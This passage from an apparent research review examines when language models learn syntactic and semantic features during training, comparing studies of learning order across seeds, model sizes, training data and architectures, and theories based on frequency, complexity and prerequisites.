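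Evanson and colleagues trained 48 models on Wikipedia text with different seeds and tested them every 100 steps on 96 sets of minimal pairs. In 64 sets, every model ended above chance. They dated each ability to the step where accuracy reached 90 percent of its final value, and the order in which abilities appeared had an average correlation of 0.743 between runs. To test whether learning was parallel, they divided the 64 sets into early, middle and late groups and checked whether accuracy rose during the first 300 steps, which it did in 95 percent of the sets.

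An early rise in accuracy is weak evidence that a model has begun to learn a construction, because the rise can come from a general bias. At the start of training, these models favored plural verbs whatever the subject, so their accuracy on sentences with plural verbs rose sharply and then fell, while accuracy on singular ones did the reverse. In the hardest sentences, where a noun near the verb differed in number from the subject, the models never got above chance. Averaging many tests smooths out sudden rises that come at different times.

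Jian and Manning avoided using accuracy partly because it can fall before it rises, which leaves the onset unclear. Their divergence measure avoids this problem by starting near zero, but it can make steady growth look like a flat period followed by an abrupt rise. For small differences, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference, so a difference at 10 percent of its eventual size produces only about 1 percent of the eventual divergence.

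The studies also tested relative clauses differently. Evanson and colleagues used subject-verb agreement, while Jian and Manning checked whether the model expected another noun after the clause. Neither result shows whether the underlying learning is sudden. Applying both measures to the same sentences and checkpoints would help.

### Sudden changes hidden in a smooth average

The loss can fall smoothly even when a model learns individual abilities suddenly, because the loss averages over many abilities that may improve at different times. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) looks for these sudden changes using POLCA, a method that breaks down the loss.

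It follows the loss on each token separately, and it divides each change in that loss among directions in the space of the model's weights. For a token x and a direction b, the contribution of one training interval is approximately

contribution = (slope of x's loss along b) × (distance the weights moved along b)

The full method also corrects for curvature. It uses the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, then groups tokens whose losses change in similar ways along the same direction.

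The team first tried POLCA on a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the column to the right. When the team grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, tokens that required carrying made up at most 51 percent of any group. With POLCA, they made up 97 percent of one group. In 36 percent of POLCA's groups, the sharpest change came after the average loss had flattened, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves.

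They then trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group of tokens that could be described by one or two parts of speech. One group contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Several groups changed suddenly along a particular direction while the ordinary loss on the same tokens fell smoothly.

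This makes it plausible that models learn many grammatical patterns abruptly without a visible drop in the loss. But the labels came mainly from parts of speech, so Kangaslahti and colleagues can't say whether semantic abilities arrive in the same way, or when. A sudden change along one direction may also have little effect on the model's predictions, because changes along other directions can cancel it. The method needs very frequent checkpoints, and they have applied it only to small models.

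### Accuracy, time axes and warm-up

Accuracy can make learning look more sudden than it is, because it counts a minimal pair as fully correct once the model gives the right sentence even a slightly higher probability. Suppose the correct sentence's advantage in log-probability is normally distributed across pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. As the average advantage grows, the scores change as follows.

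| Average advantage (nats) | Accuracy | Correct sentence's share of probability in a typical pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 62% |
| 1 | 98% | 73% |
| 2 | Almost 100% | 88% |

Accuracy is nearly perfect when the correct sentence in a typical pair gets less than 75 percent of the probability. Chen and colleagues checked whether this scoring made the change look abrupt by plotting the correct sentence's share of the probability and, for attention, the average weight on linked words. Both still changed abruptly. No one has checked Bayazit and colleagues' agreement curve this way, so part of its steepness may come from the scoring.

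How sudden a change looks also depends on the time axis. Pythia-1B's agreement accuracy rises from step 64 to step 2,000, which is only 1.4 percent of training, so the rise looks almost vertical on a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, it takes up 29 percent of the width and looks gradual. BERT's loss drop takes up about 3 percent of the first 300,000 steps on either axis. The number of training steps grows by a factor of about 1.5 during BERT's drop, 2 during the induction bump, and 31 during Pythia's rise in agreement accuracy. The first two changes are sudden, while the third is better described as early.

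A sudden change could also come from the training schedule. Developers usually start with a warm-up, raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, from near zero to its maximum. In the runs by Chen and colleagues, the warm-up ended at step 10,000, well before the loss drop. The changes also stayed abrupt when Chen and colleagues measured progress by how far the weights had moved instead of by steps. They caution that other architectures or training settings might remove the jumps. Olsson and colleagues likewise found no scheduled change that matched the induction bump.

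Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, trained small BERT models on fixed datasets of different sizes and examined each model at its lowest validation loss. The attachment score rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes. In ordinary training, the number of steps and the amount of text grow together, so the score's sudden rise during training may partly reflect how much text a model needs before it can learn syntax.

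The warm-up is harder to dismiss for Pythia. Its training configuration appears to set the warm-up at 1 percent of the run, or 1,430 steps. If so, the learning rate was still rising at step 1,000, where Ge and colleagues' features begin to form and change direction, and steps in this period would not all represent the same amount of training. If the rate rose linearly and later steps up to 2,000 were at nearly the full rate, the model had received the equivalent of about 92 full-rate steps by step 512 and about 1,285 by step 2,000. The number of steps grows about fourfold between those checkpoints, but the equivalent number of full-rate steps grows about fourteenfold, so a gradual change could look abrupt.

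Pythia's main runs can't separate these effects, because every size uses the same number of steps and the same batch size. Biderman and colleagues included some models with batches twice as large in a preliminary release, which might help distinguish the effect of the number of steps from that of the amount of text. To test the warm-up, researchers would have to train copies of one model with different warm-up lengths and save many checkpoints between steps 500 and 2,000. If the turning point moved with the end of the warm-up, the schedule would explain at least part of its timing.

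## Whether the order repeats across model sizes, training runs and data

Language models that differ in seed, size or training text learn many of the same abilities in a similar order. Most of the evidence comes from the models' predictions, and some comes from probes. The dictionary studies cover several models, but none of these studies appears to repeat its analysis on runs that differ only in seed. Researchers therefore don't know how reliably token, syntactic and semantic features emerge in the staged order.

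Repeating a training run with a different seed tests whether the order in which features emerge depends on the random starting weights and the sequence of the training text. Changing the model's size tests whether it depends on how much the model can represent. Changing the training text or the architecture tests whether it is particular to one corpus or to transformers. The order could repeat under one of these changes but not under another.

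### Comparing two orders

Researchers often measure agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. They rank the abilities by emergence time in each of two models, then take the difference d between the two ranks of each ability. For n abilities with no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here is an invented example with five abilities.

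| Ability | Emergence in model A (tokens) | Rank | Emergence in model B (tokens) | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | 1 billion | 1 | 20 billion | 2 | 1 |
| Forming a plural | 2 billion | 2 | 10 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Translating a word | 5 billion | 3 | 60 billion | 3 | 0 |
| Naming a country's capital | 20 billion | 4 | 200 billion | 5 | 1 |
| Adding two numbers | 50 billion | 5 | 100 billion | 4 | 1 |

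The last column adds up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Model B takes longer to learn everything, but this doesn't affect ρ because ρ depends only on the ranks.

Two models can learn abilities in quite different orders even when the correlation between those orders is 0.8. Suppose the same 45 of 90 abilities emerge first in both models, but the order within each half is random in each model. The expected correlation is still about 0.75. If the same abilities fall in each third instead of each half, it is about 0.89. A high correlation shows that the models share a rough order, but two abilities, such as one syntactic and one semantic, could still swap places from model to model.

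### Different seeds

The order in which grammatical abilities emerge is fairly stable across seeds. Jian and Manning's three constructions emerged in the same order in three runs, and the orders in Evanson and colleagues' 48 GPT-2 runs had an average correlation of 0.743. In 46 of those 48 runs, the model learned agreement first in simple sentences, then in questions, then across relative clauses. If the order were random, about 8 runs would match that sequence. However, the models' success with relative clauses came from sentences where the noun nearest the verb happened to have the right number, so the last step reflects a shortcut rather than syntax.

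The largest set of repeated runs is for Pythia. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 models and combined them with five existing ones, giving ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each new seed changes both the starting weights and the composition of the batches. They trained probes for seven tasks, including part of speech, dependencies, named entities, sentiment and topic.

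Probe scores began to improve around step 1,000 and rose quickly until about step 10,000. After that, most stayed fairly stable, except in the smallest models. This pattern varied little between seeds. Scores on syntactic and semantic tasks improved over the same stretch of training, so the pattern is better evidence that the two kinds of features are learned in the same period than that one follows the other.

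Two of the 50 runs, both of models with 410 million parameters, were outliers with spikes in the loss and sudden drops in accuracy. To see whether the weights could have predicted these failures, the team summarized each checkpoint with statistics such as the overall size and variance of its weights, then fitted a hidden Markov model that assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. Ordinary runs passed through the states in one direction, while the outliers returned to an earlier one. The outliers also departed from the usual path long before their accuracy fell. These runs show that training can become unstable under settings that normally work, but a model that loses abilities has not necessarily learned them in a different order.

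Agreement between seeds can also be misleading early in training. When van der Wal and colleagues compared answers to multiple-choice questions across seeds, agreement beyond chance peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000. They suspect the early models agreed because they all chose the same wrong answers.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found a similar rise and fall in next-token predictions. It measured the KL divergence between the predictions of five seeds at each of the same Pythia sizes.

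| Steps | How the seeds' predictions change | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | Hardly at all | Predictions are still almost uniform |
| 16–256 | They become much more alike | Word frequencies |
| 256–2,000 | They become much less alike | How to use context |
| After 2,000 | They slowly become more alike again, mainly in larger models | Better use of context, including induction |

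Models trained from different seeds therefore diverge in the same period that Pythia-1B learns agreement and most crosscoder features start to form. The loss keeps falling throughout, so each model is improving in a somewhat different way. The differences are larger for nouns, verbs and adjectives than for function words such as determiners and prepositions.

This weakens the argument that runs with similar loss curves must learn features in the same order, but it does not contradict a shared order. Two models can learn at the same step that a plural verb should follow "teachers" and still disagree about which verb is most likely.

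### Different sizes

The probe results also look very similar across sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues report an average correlation between model sizes of 0.99 for probe scores, 0.98 for codelength and 0.94 for the angles by which each task's directions turn between checkpoints. They calculated these values after joining the curves for all seven tasks into one series per model size. Almost any two such series would correlate strongly if every task improved during training and some tasks were easier than others at every size. The correlations show that the curves have similar shapes and levels, but they are a weak test of whether one task comes before another.

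Size did affect how well the models represented meaning. By the end of training, codelength for syntactic tasks was similar at all five sizes. For semantic tasks such as named entities and sentiment, codelength as a percentage of an untrained model's was 5 to 10 points lower in models with more than 100 million parameters than in smaller ones. A small model could therefore appear to learn semantics late or never if learning is judged by a fixed codelength threshold.

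Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, looked for features corresponding to school subjects. They ran exam questions through the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B and trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations. The autoencoder had 512 features, with only one active per question. A language model labelled the features, and the researchers matched the labels to nine subjects, such as physics and history. They then applied the same autoencoder to 25 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and to the fully trained models of all ten Pythia sizes.

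In the 12-billion-parameter model, fewer than 3 percent of the subject features were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share had passed 99 percent by the end of training, but along the way it fell by 31.8 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000. Because features keep rotating during training, a dictionary fitted to the final checkpoint can miss a feature that already exists at an earlier one, so the late rise may partly reflect when the features' directions approached their final positions.

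Sawmya and colleagues also found that features for some subjects emerged earlier than those for others, but the groups of features overlap too much to establish an order among subjects. Features for physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy were active from the first steps, while those for history, biology, chemistry and business stayed inactive until about step 10,000. However, all three history features and all six business features also count as economics features. The groups also differ in size. The five early subjects have between 12 and 29 features each and the four late ones have between 3 and 7, and a subject with more features has more chances for one of them to be active early.

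Sawmya and colleagues compared sizes using only final checkpoints, so their results show which finished models have the features rather than when each model learns them. The share of active features jumped from below 5 percent at 160 million parameters to about 95 percent at 410 million, which they interpret as a minimum size for storing such concepts. Part of the jump could come from their method. To use one dictionary for every size, they rotated each smaller model's activations to match those of the largest model as closely as possible. After rotation, the angles between texts in the smallest model correlated at only 0.34 with those in the largest, and this match improved sharply from 410 million parameters upwards. Training a separate dictionary for each small model would show whether the features are missing.

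### Different training text and architectures

An early study, *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, 2021), suggested that models learn English grammar in the same order whatever their design. The researchers trained small GPT-2 models and recorded their accuracy on each of BLiMP's 67 tests at many checkpoints. They compared two models by correlating their accuracies across the 67 tests.

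Choshen and colleagues trained four copies of a four-layer GPT-2 with different seeds and found that their accuracies on each grammatical pattern were extremely similar after 10,000 steps. Changing the training data to web pages, subtitles or news made more difference than changing the seed, although that difference shrank as training went on. A larger GPT-2 also had a correlation above 0.9 with the four-layer one at checkpoints with equal perplexity. Finished models from other projects, including a recurrent network, had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 with the small model. Each was most similar to the small model at about the checkpoint where the two had the same average accuracy. The team concludes that a model's overall performance largely predicts which grammatical patterns it has learned.

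A correlation between two models' accuracies is only indirect evidence about order, because it can be high before either model has learned any grammar. A model that uses only word frequencies gets a perfect score on 7 of the 67 tests, where the more common words are in the correct sentence, and zero on 8, where they are in the incorrect one. Two models with the same bias towards common words will therefore have similar accuracies across the tests.

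The results also give little support to the idea that models learn syntax before semantics. Scores on tests of morphology, such as agreement, improved gradually and together. Scores on tests that BLiMP classifies as mixing syntax and semantics stayed near chance. The tests it classifies as purely syntactic or purely semantic had no typical learning curve, so neither group was learned as a unit.

Michaelov and colleagues compared architectures more directly by training 18 models of 130 million to 169 million parameters, six each of a transformer, Mamba and RWKV. Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV, a modern recurrent network, carry information forward in a running summary instead of using attention. Models with the same seed received the same text at the same steps. From step 80 onwards, the probabilities the 18 models gave to words in a test set correlated at 0.93 or higher, even between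 architectures. With the public Pythia and GPT-2 runs, the study covered 1,418 checkpoints from models trained on two collections of text.

The team then predicted each model's probabilities from a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it. They measured similarity with word vectors from fastText, an older method. Every model first came to rely more on frequency, then less on frequency and more on 5-grams, and then changed more slowly. At their peak, the three properties explained between 86 and 98 percent of the variation in a model's predictions.

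The timing varied more than the order did. Larger Pythia models generally went through these phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger GPT-2 went through them later than the smaller one. Measuring training in tokens instead of steps did not bring the models' timing any closer together.

Similarity of meaning began to matter within the first 10 to 100 steps, alongside word frequency. This apparent semantic effect may come from the words themselves, because Fehlauer and colleagues found that Pythia hardly uses context at that stage. For example, common words could have vectors closer to the average of almost any sentence. The later effect is more convincing because the relationship persisted through training after the team controlled for frequency and 5-grams.

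These experiments support the first part of the staged view across architectures, but they don't test grammar. The new models could be used to test it, since they were trained for 4,000 steps and GPT-2 models with the same batch size started to learn relative clauses after about step 1,000. Applying Jian and Manning's tests to the Mamba and RWKV checkpoints would show whether attention affects the order in which models learn verb classes and relative clauses.

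### Ninety-one tasks in ten models

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison and covers larger and more recent models. It proposes the "implicit curriculum hypothesis", that models learn skills in a stable order, with simple skills before the combinations built from them. The tested models range from 410 million to 13 billion parameters and come from the Pythia, OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360 families. LLM360 includes Amber, trained mainly on ordinary text, and Crystal, trained on much more code.

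The 91 tasks consist of 53 simple ones and 38 composites. In a simple task, the model might have to turn "run" into "running" or "hello" into "bonjour". A composite chains such operations, for example turning "run" into "RUNNING". An answer is correct only if it matches exactly, and a task counts as emerged at the first checkpoint where accuracy reaches 80 percent.

Copying and simple pronoun questions came first in most models. Changes between upper and lower case followed, then word forms such as plurals, then translation and other tasks that require knowledge. The correlation between two models' orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81 over 45 pairs.

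| Models compared | Main difference | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-2 13B | Size | 0.93 |
| OLMo-2 1B and Pythia-1.4B | Family and training text | 0.92 |
| Amber 7B and Crystal 7B | Training text | 0.87 |
| OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-2 13B | Size | 0.72 |
| OLMo-2 13B and Pythia-410M | Size, family and training text | 0.64 |

The smallest OLMo-2 model agrees better with a Pythia model of similar size than with the largest OLMo-2 model, even though models in a family share much of their training text. This fits Choshen and colleagues' finding that models resemble each other most when they perform about equally well.

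Liu and colleagues made 76 comparisons between a composite task and the simpler tasks it combines. The composite emerged no earlier than its parts in 54 comparisons (71 percent). It emerged before one part in 19, which they call weak inversions, and before both in 3, which they call strong inversions. All three strong inversions involve finding a first letter. The simple version of that task uses a whole sentence and the composites use a single word, so the simple version may be harder.

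### Why agreement falls when each model sets its own standard

The high correlations depend on using the same accuracy threshold for every model. In an appendix, the team repeated the analysis for 36 pairs of models under four rules.

| A task emerges when accuracy reaches | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.860 | 0.597 | 0.955 |
| 80%, for three checkpoints in a row | 0.790 | 0.599 | 0.961 |
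| 50% of the model's best score on the task | 0.528 | 0.085 | 0.866 |
| 80% of the model's best score on the task | 0.500 | 0.077 | 0.773 |

Liu and colleagues say the drop occurs because a weak model can reach a large share of its own best score without being able to do the task. Several tasks have only 20 questions, and if a model never answers more than one correctly, its first lucky answer counts as emergence. A fixed threshold avoids this, and they argue that crossing it marks the point where the underlying computation starts to work.

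The fixed threshold may also explain the agreement, because the team ranks all tasks that never reach it together at the end. If two models fail the same half of the tasks and learn the other half in a random order, their expected correlation is still about 0.86. The real share of failed tasks may be much smaller, but composite tasks that reverse a word usually stayed at zero throughout training. Reporting the correlation only for tasks that both models eventually learn would show how much of the agreement comes from the order of learning and how much comes from some tasks being too hard for either model.

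Evanson and colleagues also used a relative rule, but the order was fairly consistent across their runs. Their models all had the same size and training text, so their final scores were probably similar, which makes a relative rule less of a problem.

The results provide little evidence about basic syntax. The team took about 20 checkpoints per model from at most the first trillion training tokens and describes the spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens, although 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. Either spacing is too coarse to show the order in which features emerge during the first 4 billion tokens, when Pythia-1B learns most of basic agreement. None of the tasks tests subject-verb agreement, and many require the model to infer the task from examples in its input, an ability it must also learn.

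### What researchers have tested with features

There is some evidence on features across model sizes and training text. Ge and colleagues saw features emerge at similar times in Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, but their results on grammatical agreement come from the smaller model, while their results on previous-token and induction features come from the larger one. Bayazit and colleagues studied three model families, but each family had its own dictionary, so they could not compare the same features across families.

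He and colleagues found a closer match across model sizes using dictionaries of readout weights. The readout reorganized in the same early period in Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. It also reorganized within the first few percent of training in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. The three Pythia models share a warm-up length and text order, either of which could help explain why their timing matches.

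No comparable evidence exists for random seeds. Pythia-160M, the size that Ge and colleagues used for their agreement test, now has ten complete runs with different seeds. A researcher could train a crosscoder on each run and check whether features for plural nouns always emerge before features for the end of a phrase.

Such a test would need more than one crosscoder per run because the features a dictionary learns also depend on its own random seed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) cites earlier work by Paulo and Belrose in which sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds learned mostly different features. It reports the same problem in transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that imitate the computation of one part of a layer. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, only 22,000 of a transcoder's roughly 1 million features recurred with another seed. Clear labels don't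 solve this, because in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), features from random transformers could get high scores for their labels without recurring across seeds. An apparent difference in order between two runs could therefore come from the dictionaries rather than the language models.

Finished models also tend to agree more in their predictions than in their activations. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared ten models, including transformers, state-space models and recurrent networks. It measured how far apart each model's predictions were for every pair of passages, then checked whether other models ranked those distances the same way. The average rank correlation was 0.88 for predictions and 0.62 for middle-layer activations. Part of the gap may come from the measure, because a model's activations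 can be stretched or rotated without changing its predictions if the later layers compensate.

Models may match more closely in what groups of components do together. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) examines circuits, the sets of attention heads and other components that carry out a task. On the task of working out which of two people receives an object, individual components changed during training, but the overall procedure stayed the same. Larger models had circuits with more components. According to van der Wal and colleagues, a variety of circuits in Pythia, including induction heads, emerge between 2 billion and 10 billion tokens regardless of model size. Comparisons across runs may therefore work better if they match features by function, such as detecting plural subjects, rather than requiring the same individual features to reappear.

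## Whether frequency, complexity or prerequisites set the order

Models learn many of the same things in a similar order, and there are three main explanations for this. A model may learn common patterns first because learning them lowers its average loss most. It may learn simple patterns first because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts its weights, tends to reach simple solutions before complex ones. Or it may have to learn some features early because later ones are built from them.

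These explanations usually make the same predictions for models trained on ordinary text. A longer sequence is usually rarer and more complex than the token pairs inside it, so all three predict that models learn the pairs first. The predictions differ when a researcher changes the text or the training.

| Situation | If frequency sets the order | If complexity does | If prerequisites do |
|---|---|---|---|
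| A rare construction becomes ten times as common | It emerges much earlier | It still emerges after simpler patterns | It emerges earlier, but not before the features it uses |
| Two patterns are equally common and useful, but one is more complex | They emerge together | The simpler one emerges first | The order depends on whether one uses the other |
| Training prevents an early feature from forming | Other features emerge on time | Other features emerge on time | Features that use it emerge late or never |

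### How much each feature lowers the loss

How strongly training favors a feature depends on how often the feature helps and by how much. Suppose one feature lowers the loss by 0.5 nats on 10 percent of tokens and another lowers it by 3 nats on 0.1 percent. The common feature lowers the average loss by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 nats per token, and the rare one by 0.001 × 3 = 0.003. The rare feature helps six times as much where it applies, but the common one reduces the average loss about 17 times as much, so gradient descent should learn it first.

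Verb agreement, which saves 0.014 nats per token in the earlier example, falls between the two. If grammatical patterns generally help with more tokens than abstract meanings do, a model that learns in order of savings would follow something like the staged order. But grammar would have no special priority, so the model should learn a common distinction in meaning before a rare grammatical construction. GPT-2 did learn to separate recipients from destinations before it learned relative clauses.

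Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory on this idea. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, or quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. It learns the most useful skills first, and the frequencies of the skills follow a power law, so the k-th most common skill helps with a share of tokens

pₖ ∝ 1/k^(α+1)

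If the number of steps needed to learn a skill is proportional to 1/pₖ, then with α = 0.4 the 10th skill takes 25 times as long as the first, and the 100th takes 631 times as long. Each skill is learned suddenly, but the average loss falls smoothly.

To test the theory, the team trained small networks on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. Each input has a marker for the subtask and 100 random bits, and the network must predict whether the number of 1s among three particular bits is odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed flat at first and then dropped, and the networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. Frequency can therefore set the order, but the experiment didn't test the effect of complexity or prerequisites, because every subtask involves three bits, which makes them equally complex, and none is part of another.

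The theory fits real text less neatly. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes rather than at one. They suggest that most predictions depend on several skills at once. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their loss gradients in the smallest model, treating each group as a possible skill. The group sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, compared with the predicted −1.08, but the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. Neither analysis tests the order of learning within one training run. Michaud and colleagues also acknowledge that skills may form a hierarchy of dependencies, which would bring prerequisites into the theory.

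Scivetti and colleagues found that Pythia-12B learned the grammar of "let alone" long before its meaning. Frequency alone can't explain this gap, but a difference in how much each reduces the loss might. The grammar helps predict the words next to the phrase every time it occurs, while the meaning may affect only an occasional word later in the passage.

### Strong patterns in linear networks

Much of the mathematical work on complexity concerns deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how such a network with one hidden layer changes throughout training. The relationship between its inputs and correct outputs breaks down into independent patterns, each with a strength s (a singular value of the input-output correlation matrix). If u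 is how much of a pattern's strength the network has learned so far, then

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is a constant that is smaller when the learning rate is higher. Growth is slow at first because u is small. The signal passes through two layers, and each layer's weights change in proportion to the weights in the other. Growth then speeds up, and it slows again as u approaches s. If u starts at a small value ε, the network learns the pattern in a time of roughly (τ/s) ln(s/ε). A pattern that is twice as strong takes about half as long.

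If two patterns have strengths of 4 and 1 and both start from u = 0.001, the stronger reaches half its final strength at 1.04τ and the weaker at 3.45τ. When the network has learned half of the stronger pattern, it has learned less than 1 percent of the weaker one. It learns the patterns in stages even though both were in the data from the start.

This order depends on the network having more than one layer of weights. In a single-layer network, every pattern approaches its full strength at the same rate, according to *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018). Each pattern is half learned after about 0.69τ, however strong it is.

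The 2018 paper applies the theory to facts about living things. Suppose a network sees a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose equally often, and learns that all four grow, that the animals move, that the plants have roots, and that each has one property of its own, such as the rose's petals. The distinction between animals and plants is then 1.73 times as strong as the distinction between the canary and the salmon or between the oak and the rose. The network learns the broad distinction first because more items and properties support it. Strength in this theory combines how often a pattern occurs with how widely it is shared, so it isn't a pure measure of complexity.

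This could explain why GPT-2 separated two classes of verbs no later than individual verbs. All 71 to-dative and motion verbs provide evidence for the distinction between recipients and destinations, while only sentences with "refund" show what is peculiar to "refund". Jian and Manning's count-based baseline can't pool evidence across verbs. But the theory does not predict that syntax is learned before semantics. A broad distinction in meaning can be stronger than a narrow grammatical one, in which case a linear network would learn it first.

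### Learning with one more unit at a time

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extended this work to other kinds of network and defined a solution's complexity more precisely, as the smallest number of units that can express it. Depending on the architecture, a unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter applied across the input) or an attention head.

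A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. Training slows down near a saddle, so the loss curve flattens. Large networks have saddles at which they compute exactly what a smaller network would. For example, two neurons with identical weights act as one, and they stay identical because they receive identical gradients. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, training starts near such a point, where the network behaves as if it had few units. It then moves through a series of saddles, using one or a few more units at each, until the network fits the data.

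In linear networks, the strengths of the patterns in the data determine the stages. In linear attention, which omits the softmax function that turns scores into attention weights, the stages arise because the heads start with different weights. Larger weights grow faster, so a head that starts slightly ahead widens its lead. In the simplest case, a weight v grows at the rate v². If two heads start with weights of 0.010 and 0.009, by time 99 the first weight has reached 1 and the second only 0.083.

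Simulations confirmed the difference. When all the patterns had equal strength, the linear network lost every plateau except the first, but the attention model kept its plateaus. Adding heads sped up the attention model, while adding neurons to the linear network made little difference.

GPT-2's grammatical abilities emerged in a largely stable order across random seeds, so the training text, rather than the starting weights, probably determines most of that order. The starting weights could still determine which head performs each function.

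These models differ from a transformer trained on text. The exact solutions assume squared error, uncorrelated inputs and small starting weights, whereas language models are trained on negative log probability and their inputs contain many correlated words. In the 2013 paper, a nonlinear network behaved much like the linear one, but the paper cautions that this probably depends on the problem. Zhang and colleagues analyzed training dynamics only in two-layer networks, and they leave open which parts of a transformer would start using more units at each stage. They also found that larger starting weights shorten the plateaus.

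The optimizer also matters because language models are usually trained with Adam, which divides each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients, so a small gradient doesn't always mean slow learning. Michaud and colleagues still found a rough frequency order when they used Adam on their artificial task.

Complexity also means something different here than in the crosscoder studies. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate how broad each feature's meaning was, while Zhang and colleagues measured complexity by counting units. The theory does not imply that a semantic feature needs more heads or neurons than a syntactic one.

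### Features that use other features

Previous-token features are the clearest candidates for prerequisites, because induction depends on them. They do form before induction features in Pythia, but that alone is weak evidence, since they are also simpler and probably useful on more tokens. Interventions are more informative. For example, when Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention in BERT, the sharp rise in grammatical accuracy disappeared.

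The order in which composite tasks emerge is also limited evidence that prerequisites set the order. In a study of 91 tasks, Liu and colleagues found that composites usually emerged no earlier than their parts, but this could happen even if the model didn't build the composite skill from the simpler ones. Suppose a model does each of two steps correctly 85 percent of the time, with independent errors. It will do both correctly about 72 percent of the time, so each part will have passed the study's 80 percent threshold before the composite does. Composites such as "RUNNING" are probably also rarer in text than their parts, so frequency predicts the same order.

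Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curve of each composite from tasks with similar internal representations. Using all the other tasks, they explained 68 to 84 percent of the variation, depending on the model. Using only the simple tasks increased the average error in every model, by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1. Evidently, knowing when a model learns simple skills is not enough to predict accurately when it will combine them.

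They also describe earlier work with a stricter test, in which skill A counts as a prerequisite for skill B if training on data for A reduces the data needed to learn B. This test identifies prerequisites by experiment rather than by how a researcher constructed the tasks.

A prerequisite may be useless for predicting the next token when the model computes it. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, distinguish three ways in which a model can learn a feature at a given position in the text:

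- **Direct learning:** the feature helps predict the next token.
- **Pre-caching:** the feature helps with later tokens, whose attention heads retrieve it.
- **Circuit sharing:** the feature is useful at other positions, and the model uses the same weights at every position.

The team turned off pre-caching by blocking the training signal that runs from later predictions back to earlier positions, a method they call myopic training. They turned off circuit sharing by using one set of weights for the early positions and another for the rest.

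In one of their artificial tasks, each sequence starts with random tokens. The second part contains only the tokens that most often followed "A" in the first part. A two-layer model can solve this in much the same way as induction. Its first layer marks the tokens that came after "A", and its second layer retrieves them. Marking them doesn't help the model predict the random part. The myopic models could not learn the task, whether or not they shared weights across positions.

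In this task, a later ability depends on an earlier feature, and the feature depends on a training signal from that ability. This resembles the slow start in a deep linear network, where each layer's weights grow at a rate limited by the other layer's weights. It also makes the explanations harder to separate, because the early feature still forms by lowering the loss, though at later tokens.

Rofin and colleagues then trained small models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical dependencies about as well as they did without it. Simple syntactic features therefore seem to form mainly because they help predict the next token. They may still have prerequisites, provided those also help predict the next token.

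A feature representing each token's position in the story did depend on pre-caching, and this influence appeared only partway through training. If abstract semantic features also form mainly because they help predict later tokens, they might emerge late for the same reason. But position in a story isn't clearly a semantic property, and the experiment did not test others.

The team couldn't repeat the training experiments on a large model, so they switched off individual features in the trained Gemma 2 2B. The features whose removal had an unusually strong effect on later tokens relative to the next token were often related to code or other formal text. This result describes what the features do after training, so it doesn't show when they emerged.

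### Teaching nested structure before language

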